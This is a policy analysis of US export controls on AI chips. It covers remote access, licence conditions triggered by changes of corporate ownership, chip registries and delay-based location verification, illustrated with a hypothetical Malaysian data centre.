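BIS calls section 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls". Before this rule, a Chinese company couldn't receive 8,000 H100s anywhere in the world without a licence, but it could rent the same 8,000 from Meranti Compute and train the same model. If the controls are meant to limit computing power, there is little point in stopping the purchase and allowing the rental. In a press release, BIS (2026) describes the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, and says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, which is unusual for a BIS regulation.

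The rule has support in Congress. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years".

It also makes hidden ownership less useful. Someone who secretly buys a data centre to supply a Chinese group now needs a licence for that use, whoever appears on the share register. If BIS discovers the arrangement, it can rely on how the company used its chips, without having to prove that the sale of the company was a transfer. This puts BIS in a much stronger legal position than before November 2026. But it still has to find out what is running in a building in Johor and for whom, and an owner who hides their own identity has reason to hide the customer's too.

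### Objections from lawyers, industry and host countries

Some lawyers doubt that BIS has clear authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS explicit power to regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* attributes the bill partly to a widely perceived gap in the agency's powers. Opponents of the November rule can argue that Congress would not need such a bill if BIS already had the power.

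BIS has a good answer for new shipments. Section 744.24 regulates the export of a chip for a particular use, as older rules do for nuclear or missile work, and doesn't treat the rental itself as an export. The answer is less convincing for chips that arrived years ago without a licence, because BIS must then treat a new customer as a new end use. But the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer includes a change in end use, so BIS may well win that argument too. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts these rules from the usual judicial review of federal regulations, which would make a legal challenge harder.

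Morrison Foerster say that several of the rule's assertions about the legal status of older data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access are "contestable". BIS's earlier statements about cloud computing gave operators good reason to think these services were lawful. If BIS now treated some of the older arrangements as violations, General Prohibition Ten could prevent anyone who knew about the violations from financing, servicing or buying the chips. A buyer of such a data centre would want BIS to say clearly whether its arrangements were lawful before paying for it.

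BIS also issued the rule without first asking for comments. Johnson cites the American Action Forum, a policy research group, which notes that agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies. Moving quickly had a practical benefit, because months of advance notice would have let Chinese companies sign long leases and operators stock up on chips. But the rule's details have large effects, especially the threshold and the method for combining linked sites, and companies must already comply with them while they comment. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

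Data-centre operators in Southeast Asia and their lenders will probably lose the most. Garcia Herrero says Chinese companies dominate the market for renting computing power there, and expects both financiers and Chinese AI companies to lose out. An operator that borrowed against a long lease to a Chinese customer may lose the income but still have to repay the loan.

That could lead to more changes of control. If Meranti Compute had leased half its chips to a Chinese company and could not get a licence to continue, it might have to find a new investor quickly, sell the business or default. The buyers most willing to pay for 8,000 installed chips would include people acting for the customer that had just lost access to them. BIS could reduce this risk by watching operators that are refused a licence under the 90-day provision, since it will know who they are and that they are losing a large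 customer.

Host governments have their own reasons to dislike the rule. It puts their countries in a riskier category than their neighbours and favours American-owned data centres over local ones. BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or Entity List designations. A small country that relies on exports to the United States can't easily ignore that warning.

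Malaysia's first public steps dealt with blacklisted companies, not the rule itself. On 24 November, the day after BIS listed Megaspeed and six related companies, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reported that the government was preparing an advisory for operators. Malaysia advised them not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

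This advice goes further than the Entity List, which restricts the supply of goods and does not stop a Malaysian landlord from renting out a hall. But it applies to seven names, so an operator could follow it and still lease the same space to a new company with the same people behind it. Malaysia could help more by using information that BIS lacks. Its companies registrar already collects the names of beneficial owners, and the trade ministry could check those names for the fairly small number of companies that run large AI data centres.

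## Can a licence be made to follow control of the company?

Several American licensing systems already treat a new owner as a new licence holder. Nobody can lawfully take control of a company that runs a nuclear reactor or a television station in the United States without the regulator's consent, even by buying a holding company several levels above it. BIS could write a similar condition into its chip licences. The condition would probably work against companies that want to keep buying American chips, but much less well against a foreign owner who hides the takeover and needs nothing more from the United States.

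### Four licences that follow control

| Licence | What triggers the duty | When | What the agency can do | If the company ignores the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms-export registration | Sale of ownership or control to a foreign person | 60 days' notice before the sale | Refuse or revoke export licences | Fines, loss of export rights, prosecution if wilful |
| Nuclear reactor licence | Any direct or indirect transfer of control | Consent before the transfer | Refuse, or attach conditions | Fines, orders, loss of the licence |
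| Broadcasting or radio licence | Any direct or indirect transfer of control | Consent before the transfer | Refuse, attach conditions or hold a hearing | Fines, loss of the licence |
| Security clearance for a company | Negotiations with a foreign buyer, or a change in foreign ties | When the negotiations begin | Require limits on the owner's power | Loss of the clearance |

Section 122.4 of the State Department's arms regulations (22 CFR 122.4) requires a company to notify the department at least 60 days before it is sold to a foreign buyer. The department can't veto the sale itself, but officials can use the 60 days to decide whether the company should keep its export licences, or to raise the deal with CFIUS. A sale to an American buyer requires only a notice within five days afterwards. The regulations presume foreign control once foreigners hold 25 percent of the votes, unless one American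 holds at least as much.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must consent to any transfer of control of a nuclear licence, whether direct or indirect, voluntary or involuntary (10 CFR 50.80). If the EAR had similar wording, the sale of Meranti Holdings would plainly need permission. The commission's rules also allow a bank to take a mortgage over a reactor without permission, but the bank can't take possession until the commission licenses it to do so.

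For decades, federal law also barred companies under foreign ownership, control or domination from holding a reactor licence. Congress relaxed this in 2024 for owners from most OECD countries and India, and the commission amended its rules in 2026. Every licence holder must still get consent for a transfer.

Section 310(d) of the Communications Act (47 USC 310(d)) requires broadcasters and users of radio spectrum to get the consent of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before control of the company changes. A majority of the votes counts as control, but someone can also control a company without one. The FCC looks at who runs daily operations, hires and dismisses staff, sets policy, pays the bills and receives the profits. If a company goes bankrupt, whoever takes over applies within 30 days afterwards, because they could not have asked for consent in advance.

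Security clearances have the widest test. A company that handles classified information is under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign party has the power to direct its decisions in a way that could endanger that information, even if the party has never used that power and owns no shares. The government's questionnaire covers foreign shareholders with 5 percent or more, debts to foreigners, and any single foreign customer that provides at least 5 percent of revenue. The answers would reveal a Chinese customer that had paid for half of Meranti Compute's building.

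A company can keep its security clearance after a foreign takeover. Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner keeps the shares and the profits but gives nearly all its voting rights to American citizens whom the government has approved.

### Two refusals and a missed owner

A change of owner can make a company ineligible for a licence. UniStar, which planned a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, began as an equal joint venture between the American company Constellation and EDF, a French company that was mostly state-owned. In 2010 Constellation sold its half to EDF. UniStar's name, site and application stayed the same, but a licensing board ruled in 2012 that it was ineligible, and the commission upheld the ruling in 2013. After the recent changes to the law, a French owner might well be acceptable.

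UniStar had not built anything, so refusing it a licence was fairly easy. Regulators would have had a much harder choice if EDF had bought out its partner after the reactor was already running.

The FCC's treatment of Sinclair, an American broadcaster, is a closer parallel to the problem of nominees. In 2017 Sinclair agreed to buy Tribune Media for $3.9 billion, but had to sell some stations to stay within ownership limits. It proposed to sell WGN, a large Chicago station, for $60 million to a company owned by a car-dealership executive with business ties to Sinclair's chairman. Sinclair would have provided many of the station's services and held an option to buy it back.

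In July 2018 the FCC sent Sinclair's merger with Tribune to a hearing, partly to find out whether Sinclair would remain the real party behind WGN after the station was sold. Tribune abandoned the merger the next month. A share register would have shown WGN's new owner as having no stake in Sinclair. The FCC had doubts because it could read the service agreement, the option and the price before the sale closed.

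The FCC also had outside help, because it publishes applications and lets competitors and the public object, which many did. American law generally keeps BIS licence applications confidential, so BIS would have to find the suspicious terms itself or find another way to ask for comments on proposed takeovers.

The same system failed for years with Truphone, the American arm of a British mobile company. Russian investors, including Roman Abramovich, held large indirect stakes in Truphone. In April 2022 the FCC proposed fining it $660,639 for apparently changing control without approval and exceeding its permitted level of foreign ownership. The system failed even though the FCC had direct authority over Truphone's operations in the United States, which BIS lacks over a data centre in Johor. Italy's consent rule failed in much the same way at Alpi Aviation, where police discovered the sale by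 accident.

### What BIS asked of approved data centres

BIS came closest to such a system with its Validated End User programme. It approves a trusted buyer in advance, and suppliers can then ship to that buyer without a separate licence each time. The programme began with factories in China and India. BIS extended it to data centres in October 2024 and expected only about ten applications, according to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024).

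An applicant had to describe its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, its ties to governments and armed forces, and its current and potential customers. Its national government had to give the United States assurances about how the technology would be used. Once approved, the data centre had to report twice a year which chips it held, when they had arrived, how it was using them and who its customers were. American officials could inspect these records on site. The data centre could move chips within a country only between its own approved locations.

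These terms had no separate clause for a takeover. But BIS treated the application as a continuing statement of fact, and the data centre had to report "any material or substantive change" promptly. Since BIS had examined the owners before approving the company, a new controlling owner would surely be such a change. However, the company could meet this requirement by reporting the sale promptly after it closed, and BIS had no express power to approve the buyer first.

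BIS could withdraw the approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, all the departments on the review committee must agree to approve a company, but a majority can remove it. This is sensible for a change of owner, because one hesitant department can't block the removal of a doubtful company.

The names on the programme's older list reveal little about ownership. In October 2024 a supplier would still have seen only Intel's name in the entry for Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), although the South Korean company SK hynix had bought Intel's Dalian factory in December 2021. Intel went on making chips there until 2025 under the terms of the sale, so the entry wasn't necessarily wrong, and BIS must have known about such a public deal.

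The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added much stricter terms. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* required approved data centres and their parents and subsidiaries to be free of Chinese ownership, control or influence. It borrowed this test from the rules on security clearances, so it covered influence even where no shares were held. Officials were also to consider a company's finances and any intelligence concerns about its owners and managers.

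An approved company had to report every equity stake held in it by firms based in Macau or Country Group D:5, and any debt it owed them. The only exception was for investments below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, in companies whose shares traded mainly on an exchange in a close American ally. A private company such as Meranti Compute would have had to report even a $50,000 loan from a Chinese bank. It would also have had to account twice a year for chips it had lost, damaged, moved or resold.

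These would have been the best ownership rules for AI chips in the EAR, but a company could avoid them by not seeking approval. They were also part of a rule that BIS acknowledges it never enforced.

BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, which almost certainly ended the strict terms. It is less clear whether the 2024 programme survived. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter, reports that BIS removed the whole data-centre framework, but elsewhere describes the change as the end of its "caps". Morrison Foerster say that BIS removed "most of" the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had created the data-centre programme three months before that rule, so it could have repealed the later additions without ending the programme. An operator that wants approval should ask BIS whether it still takes applications.

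Even at its strongest, the programme's main penalties were the loss of approval and of future chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has revoked approvals before. In 2025, its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations* ended the validated end-user status of chip factories in China, including those of Samsung and SK hynix. BIS gave the companies about four months before the change took effect. It said it intended to license what they needed to keep existing factories running, but not to expand them. The revocation changed what the factories could buy but did not affect the machines they already had.

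### Conditions on sales to China and the Gulf

BIS's January 2026 conditions for selling H200 chips to China mostly concern supply and use. The Federal Register text limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia ships 1 million H200s for US use, it can ship at most 500,000 to China and Macau. The buyer must also check its own customers so that prohibited parties can't use the chips remotely, a duty that continues after delivery.

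A laboratory in the United States must test each shipment before export, though it can test a sample from each batch. The law firm Pillsbury notes that no company based in Macau or Country Group D:5 may control the laboratory. BIS therefore set a rule on who can control the firm that tests the chips, but the published conditions contain no comparable rule for a later change in who controls the buyer. A Chinese buyer could pass from a private owner to a military supplier after the chips arrive. If the new owner then used the chips for military work, other EAR controls could apply, but BIS would have to find out about that use.

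In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It said both companies would have to meet strict security and reporting requirements. Neither the department nor the companies appear to have published any condition about a change of owner. The licences may contain one, since the department can negotiate private terms. A published condition would be more useful, because lenders and possible buyers of the companies would know about it before they signed anything.

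### China's review of the Manus sale

China has used its own laws to examine a foreign takeover of a company that had left the country. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, reportedly for more than $2 billion. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfers and overseas investment. It was concerned about technology and staff that came from China, not about chips.

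News reports in April 2026 said that China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. The agency acted under the rules for reviewing foreign investment, so the case is an imperfect example of an export-control agency vetoing a takeover. But the commerce ministry's review had treated the sale of a company as a possible export of its know-how.

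China also had leverage that BIS usually lacks. The Financial Times reported in March that China had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country during the review. The owners of Meranti Compute live in Singapore and may never visit the United States. Even with that leverage, China made its decision four months after the announcement, so it had to ask the parties to undo a deal they had already carried out.

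### Notice or consent?

Meranti Compute's order for 2,000 more chips in 2027 needs a licence, so BIS could add a condition about ownership. The simplest condition would require Meranti to tell BIS 60 days before any change of control. A stricter one would forbid the change until BIS agreed.

BIS could probably manage either. In the earlier illustrative model, 1,000 chip-holding companies would file about 40 notices a year, a small addition to the 30,000 or more licence applications BIS handles. The burden would fall mainly on honest sellers. A data-centre company that is short of cash may not be able to wait 60 days for an investor, and buyers will offer less for a business if an American agency might stop the sale.

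The best arrangement would probably combine the two. Every change of control would need advance notice, and the sale could go ahead after 60 days unless BIS objected. BIS would have to give consent only if the buyer had owners, lenders or major customers in Macau or Country Group D:5, had an owner on a restricted-party list, or couldn't show who its owners were. A Japanese pension fund would face a short delay, while a new Singapore company that had one director and couldn't explain where its money came from would need BIS's consent before the sale.

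Lenders need a separate rule. BIS could let a bank take over a failing operator at once and report the takeover within 30 days, as the FCC does after a bankruptcy, provided the bank doesn't sell the company or the chips without approval.

If buyers need consent once their stake reaches a set percentage, they have a reason to stop just below it, as the Affiliates Rule showed. A low percentage works better as a trigger for reporting. Meranti could report every stake of 5 or 10 percent, every large loan and every customer that takes a large share of its computing power. BIS could then decide who has control, so exporters would not have to, and a company that disclosed the facts would be safe.

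The duty to report a change of control also has to bind people who would know about it. Meranti Compute's directors might not know that someone had sold a Virgin Islands company at the top of the ownership chain. BIS could refuse to license the chips until the ultimate owner also signed the condition and promised to make any buyer sign it. Suppliers and banks could have a narrower duty to report any change they learn about.

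The licence condition would not cover two sets of chips. The 8,000 chips that Meranti bought in 2024 came without a licence, although BIS could ask Meranti to accept the condition for all its chips in return for licensing the new ones. Corporate groups based in America need no licence for Malaysia, so BIS would have to add an ownership condition to the exclusion they use. The condition could also lapse by accident if BIS took Malaysia off its list of risky destinations, because the chips would then no longer need a licence.

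### If BIS refuses the buyer

A refusal is simple to handle if the parties have waited for the decision before closing the sale, because the family keeps the company and looks for another buyer. It is much harder to handle once the sale has closed, so the licence should specify in advance what happens to the chips.

| Remedy | Effect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sale | The family gets the company back | The family may have spent the money or refuse |
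| Sell the chips to an approved operator | The new owner keeps the building and loses the chips | A forced sale brings a low price |
| Appoint a proxy board | Approved directors decide who uses the chips | Staff may still follow the owner's wishes |
| Stop using the chips | Nobody gets the computing power | Innocent customers lose their service |
| End future supplies | Existing chips keep running | The owner may not need more |

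A proxy board is attractive for a sale to a mixed group of buyers, since it lets investors keep their profits without letting them choose the company's customers. It suits a Shenzhen buyer less well, because the American version relies on directors whom American courts can reach and on officials who inspect the company regularly. BIS would need local directors with similar independence, and would have to trust them to oversee a building it rarely visits.

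If a restricted party buys the company outright, requiring a sale of the chips within, say, 90 days seems the better remedy. Nvidia or a large cloud company could agree beforehand to buy them at a price that falls each year. The family would then know roughly what it stood to lose, and an approved buyer would already be available. However, forcing the new owner to hand over the chips would require a court in Malaysia, unless it were technically possible for the chips themselves to enforce the condition.

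### An owner who doesn't report

Suppose Meranti accepts the condition and receives its 2,000 chips. The family then sells the Virgin Islands company to a Shenzhen buyer, and nobody tells BIS, which may not find out for years, if at all.

The condition makes the sale a breach of the licence, whereas without it the sale probably breaks no rule. General Prohibition Nine then applies, and anyone who knows about the breach risks violating General Prohibition Ten by servicing, financing or buying those 2,000 chips. BIS would no longer have to show that a share sale is an in-country transfer.

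An annual declaration would add to this. If Meranti's directors and ultimate owner had to state every year who controlled the company, who had lent it money and who had a say over its customers, the family could conceal the facts only by making a false statement to an American agency. Proving that a signed statement was false is often easier than proving who really directs a company. Such a declaration from Megaspeed in 2024 would have had to explain Alice Huang's position.

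BIS's power to respond to a breach depends on what the new owner still needs from American suppliers. The strongest example is ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. In April 2018 BIS cut it off from American suppliers for breaking an earlier settlement, and within a month ZTE said its main operations had stopped. To get its supplies back, it agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board and senior managers. But ZTE needed American parts for every phone it made, while a data centre needs its supplier most before the chips arrive.

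Denying repairs would hurt such an owner slowly. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 220 unexpected interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days, equivalent to about 9 percent of the chips in a year. Many of those faults were probably temporary. Even if every one had destroyed a chip, an owner with no replacements would still have about 69 percent of its chips after four years (0.91^4). Withholding software updates and technical support would also hurt, but the owner could get help from engineers outside the United States who didn't know or didn't care about the breach. BIS has also been reluctant to cut off servicing, and its May 2026 guidance let it continue.

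A bond would let BIS collect a penalty without having to reach the owner. Before delivery, Meranti's bank would guarantee to pay BIS if anyone broke the ownership condition. The less likely BIS is to discover a breach, the larger the bond must be. Suppose the 2,000 chips cost $60 million and a restricted buyer gains $18 million by taking them over secretly. If BIS has an 18.5 percent chance of discovering the sale within four years, as in the low-check version of the model, the bond must exceed about $97 million for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. At a 59 percent chance, $31 million is enough.

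The first bond costs more than the chips, and few honest operators could afford it. The second is expensive but conceivable for a large order, especially if BIS let companies with a good record post less. A bond therefore can't make up for a lack of inspections. It would also need clear terms for payment, because a bank will resist paying if the meaning of "control" is open to argument. Operators will object if the agency that keeps the money also decides whether they broke the condition.

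Lenders may be the most useful allies for BIS in enforcing its licence condition. Loan agreements for data centres commonly let the lender demand repayment after a change of control and require the borrower to send regular financial reports. Lenders therefore have rights to information that BIS and Nvidia lack. If BIS made its condition public, lenders could write it into their loan agreements, and an unapproved sale would put the company in default.

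Relying on lenders to detect a takeover also has limits. A rich buyer can repay the loan, or a Chinese bank can refinance it. A bank that learns of a breach may also have to stop financing the chips that secure its loan, so it has a reason not to look closely. BIS could reduce that problem by promising that a bank that promptly reports a hidden takeover will be allowed to recover its money through an approved sale.

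An owner with no debt, no plans to expand and no assets in the United States could ignore nearly all of these pressures, but could not ignore the host country so easily. The 2024 data-centre programme already required assurances from an applicant's government. BIS could also ask Malaysia for a specific assurance that its law requires large AI data centres to report changes of control. Meranti's directors would then have to answer to a court in their own country if they failed to report one.

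## Can the chips be tracked from one owner to the next?

An owner can ignore a duty to report changes of control, so BIS would benefit from a source of information that doesn't depend on the owner's honesty. Most proposals for tracking AI chips check where the chips are. But a share sale changes who owns the company without moving the chips. If the family sells Meranti Holdings to a Shenzhen company, a tracking system will correctly show 8,000 H100s in Johor both before and after the sale.

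Tracking can help BIS notice a new owner only if someone links the chip records to records of who controls the companies that hold the chips.

### Measuring distance by delay

Delay-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret cryptographic key and keeps a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check the chip's digital signature but can't forge it.
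2. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the number is new each time.
4. The server stops the timer, checks the signature and calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The time a chip takes to answer a server limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 km. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it is no more than about 300 km away. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, would need at least 20 milliseconds. A reply within 3 milliseconds could therefore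 come from Johor or Singapore, but not from China.

A slow answer proves much less, because a delay of 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in southern China or from one in Johor on a congested network. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest answer, and officials can look into a chip that never answers quickly.

Avellar and Grunewald report estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run a network of landmark servers. Even the higher annual figure is about 5 percent of the price of Meranti Compute's 8,000 chips. A rudimentary version of the software already works on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for its newer Blackwell chips.

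The method works only when a chip is running and connected to a network, so it can't detect a diversion while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Someone could also interfere with the timing or take over a landmark server. Avellar and Grunewald suggest making both attacks harder by placing many servers near high-risk countries and registering each chip at a specific site.

A successful test shows that a chip with a particular key was near a particular server at a particular time. It doesn't show who controls the company that runs the chip, or whose programs are on it.

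### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Congressional leaders then agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December.

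The text of the defence bill came out on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote that week. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the bill takes language from the Chip Security Act.

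The committee's version of the bill doesn't prescribe a technology. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Commerce Department could rely on inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips. The department would have a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, so a dishonest company could prepare for each visit.

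The committee's version would do little to track ownership. Rehman quotes its purpose as verifying whether a chip has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern", and a chip that stays in Johor under a new owner hasn't moved. The requirement would also apply only to chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a country, so on the narrow reading of "transfer" it wouldn't cover Meranti Compute's installed chips.

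Moving ahead of Congress, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional since 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software combines server data with communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery and that the software's records support BIS audits.

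Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, a total that includes other makers' chips.

Nvidia's requirement would apply to Meranti Compute as long as it rents out its chips. If a new owner cancelled the other customers' contracts and kept all 8,000 chips for itself, Meranti would arguably no longer be a cloud company, and the requirement would lapse just when BIS would most want to know about the chips. Nvidia also has less influence over a company that has stopped buying. A new owner who turned the software off would risk losing future chips and support, but would keep the chips it already had.

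### What a chip registry would record

A chip registry records each chip's serial number, holder and location. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found that seven included a registry of chip locations.

BIS has no registry of chips' serial numbers and owners. Avellar and Grunewald propose that it create one, ideally including chips that companies resell from one foreign country to another. They want it mainly so that BIS can pick chips at random for inspection and notice when two companies' reports conflict. But the registry would list the company that holds each chip, not who owns that company, so all 8,000 entries would still correctly read "Meranti Compute Sdn. Bhd." after the sale of Meranti Holdings.

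The registry therefore needs a second set of records, with one entry for each company. The table shows how such a system could work.

| Record | What it holds | Who supplies it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Serial number, model, public key | Manufacturer | Never |
| Chip | Holder's company registration number, site | Seller at delivery, then the holder | Resale or move |
| Chip | Whether it is running, stored, broken or scrapped | Holder | Repair or retirement |
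| Chip | Licence number and conditions | BIS | New or amended licence |
| Company | Ultimate parent, beneficial owners, major lenders and customers | The company, with checks against outside data | Change of control |

Each chip record contains the holder's registration number, which links the two sets of records. When a company's record changes, that number can be used to list every chip the company holds.

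The registry could require both the seller and the buyer to confirm a resale before recording it. Suppose Meranti Compute sells 500 chips to another operator in Penang. Meranti enters the serial numbers and the buyer's registration number, and the buyer confirms the purchase and gives the new site. Meranti remains responsible for the chips until the buyer confirms, so it has a reason to report the sale and make sure the buyer confirms it. The registry would check the buyer's company record before accepting the change.

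Resellers would need to do the same, or the registry would not show where chips went between the manufacturer and the data centre. This would be the hardest part to run, because Nvidia's few major distributors supply many small resellers around the world, and a reseller with no plans to buy again may not bother to file.

The registry would also start with large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to the company that owns them, and that hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner. BIS could add new chips from sales records, but it would have to ask holders to report older ones.

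The US aircraft registry already works partly this way. Under federal aviation rules (14 CFR 47.41), an aircraft's registration ends if the company it is registered to stops being a US citizen. For this purpose, a company generally stops being a citizen if foreigners acquire more than 25 percent of its votes or take actual control. A share sale can therefore end a registration even if the aircraft never moves, though some foreign-owned companies can still register aircraft that they use mainly in the United States. The government still depends on the company to report the change, and many foreign owners lawfully register their aircraft through American trustees, so it may be hard to tell from the registry who benefits.

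### The sale of Meranti Holdings

Suppose BIS sets up the joined registry and Meranti Compute agrees to register its 8,000 chips in return for a licence to buy 2,000 more. The company record names Meranti Holdings as Meranti Compute's parent and the family as the beneficial owners. The family then sells Meranti Holdings to the Shenzhen company without telling anyone.

The chip records don't change, and the chips still respond to the server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds. But Singapore's company register now lists a new shareholder for Meranti Holdings. A commercial data service that monitors the register reports the change, perhaps within a few weeks, and the system marks Meranti's company record as out of date. BIS receives an alert that a company with 10,000 controlled chips may have a new parent in China.

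BIS then writes to Meranti Compute and asks who owns it, who paid for the shares, and whether it will have new customers. If Meranti doesn't answer by the deadline, BIS can send an officer and hold up Meranti's next order. An inquiry like this takes very little work, and BIS learns of the takeover within months.

The registry would receive no alert if the family instead sold a British Virgin Islands company above Meranti Holdings in the ownership chain, or if a nominee shareholder began taking instructions from someone new. Joining the two sets of records makes good use of existing ownership data, but it can't reveal changes that nobody has recorded.

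BIS might still detect a change of owner from the chips, because a new owner often has new plans for them. If 3,000 chips stop reporting for a month, or Meranti starts moving chips to another company's site, the system could prompt BIS to check who controls Meranti as well as where the chips are. At Megaspeed, a registry would have given officials the serial numbers they needed to check the reported shortfall, and a reason to ask who controlled the company.

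A patient owner who keeps the same chips in the same racks would also avoid these queries. Someone would have to check the company's records to find that owner.

### Avellar and Grunewald's ten checks

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten compliance checks that they think BIS or others could put into practice in about a year. A "high" rating for effectiveness means the check is difficult to evade for any of three kinds of opponent: well-funded groups with links to a state, companies that buy through shells, and brokers set up to resell chips. "Medium" means a sophisticated opponent could evade it, and "low" means one with moderate resources could. The two researchers based the ratings on their own judgment and didn't test the checks.

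The table's last column, which isn't part of their ratings, is about whether each check would reveal the new parent after the family sells Meranti Holdings.

| Check | Effectiveness | Maturity | Would it reveal Meranti's new parent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Relatively established | No |
| On-site inspections | High | Established | Only if inspectors ask about owners |
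| Remote video inspections | Medium | Relatively established | No |
| Video walkthroughs that an auditor directs | Medium | Relatively established | No |
| Random return requests | High | Novel | No |
| Delay-based location verification | High | Novel | No |
| Enhanced customer checks | Medium | Established | Only at the next order |
| Audits of customer checks | Medium | Relatively established | Only at the next order |
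| Comparing declared use with line of business | Low | Relatively established | Perhaps, if the business changes |
| Audits of computing power supplied to customers | Medium | Novel | Not directly, but they could show work for the new parent |

All three checks rated "high" verify where chips are, so a government that adopted only those checks would be no better at noticing takeovers. The ratings were designed for export violations in general, not takeovers in particular.

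**Inspections.** An inspector compares the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the records. Sampling works well for missing chips. If an operator has replaced 5 percent of its chips with fakes, an inspector who tests 60 has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one fake (1 − 0.95^60). The inspector has to test the chips and not just read the labels, given the replica servers alleged in the Super Micro case. One defendant in that case also allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection, so Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the identity of the people who show them around. They also suggest verifying a powered-on chip's identity with its cryptographic key.

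Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the early 1990s, partly because they concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared. The agency later began to consider a much wider range of information about each country. Chip inspectors who only count the chips a company declares could similarly miss a change in who owns the company.

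Under a system of **random return requests**, BIS would name a few chips by serial number and give the holder 24 to 48 hours to send them to an American embassy or trade office, which would check them and send them back. A company that had smuggled its chips to China would struggle to meet the deadline. The disruption would be small, because data centres already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. At that rate, a data centre the size of Meranti's already replaces about 36 a year. The requests would not reveal a takeover, however, because the new owner could send the chips to the embassy in Kuala Lumpur as easily as the old one.

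**Enhanced customer checks** address the problem of hidden owners most directly. For high-risk sales, the exporter would collect the names of the buyer's parent companies, beneficial owners, executives and large shareholders, and compare them with government lists and commercial ownership data. It would also give BIS a signed statement that it had verified the owners. Avellar and Grunewald think the checks can expose hidden ownership before a sale but "cannot be used as an ongoing monitoring tool".

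That limit matters more here than any of the ratings. An exporter that checked Meranti Compute thoroughly in 2024 would have correctly found that a Singaporean family owned it, but that check would not show who owned it in 2027. The registry could repeat the database searches every month, and a licence condition could give BIS the right to see the shareholder agreements and loan contracts that an exporter can't demand after delivery.

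Audits would show whether exporters had done these checks properly. BIS could require an audit for every customer that buys more than a set number of chips in a year, and compare the audit reports with shipping records to find customers that an exporter had left out.

**Audits of computing power** would examine a cloud company's billing records and the logs that show which customer used which chips. To estimate the total computation, an auditor would multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reached and the time they ran.

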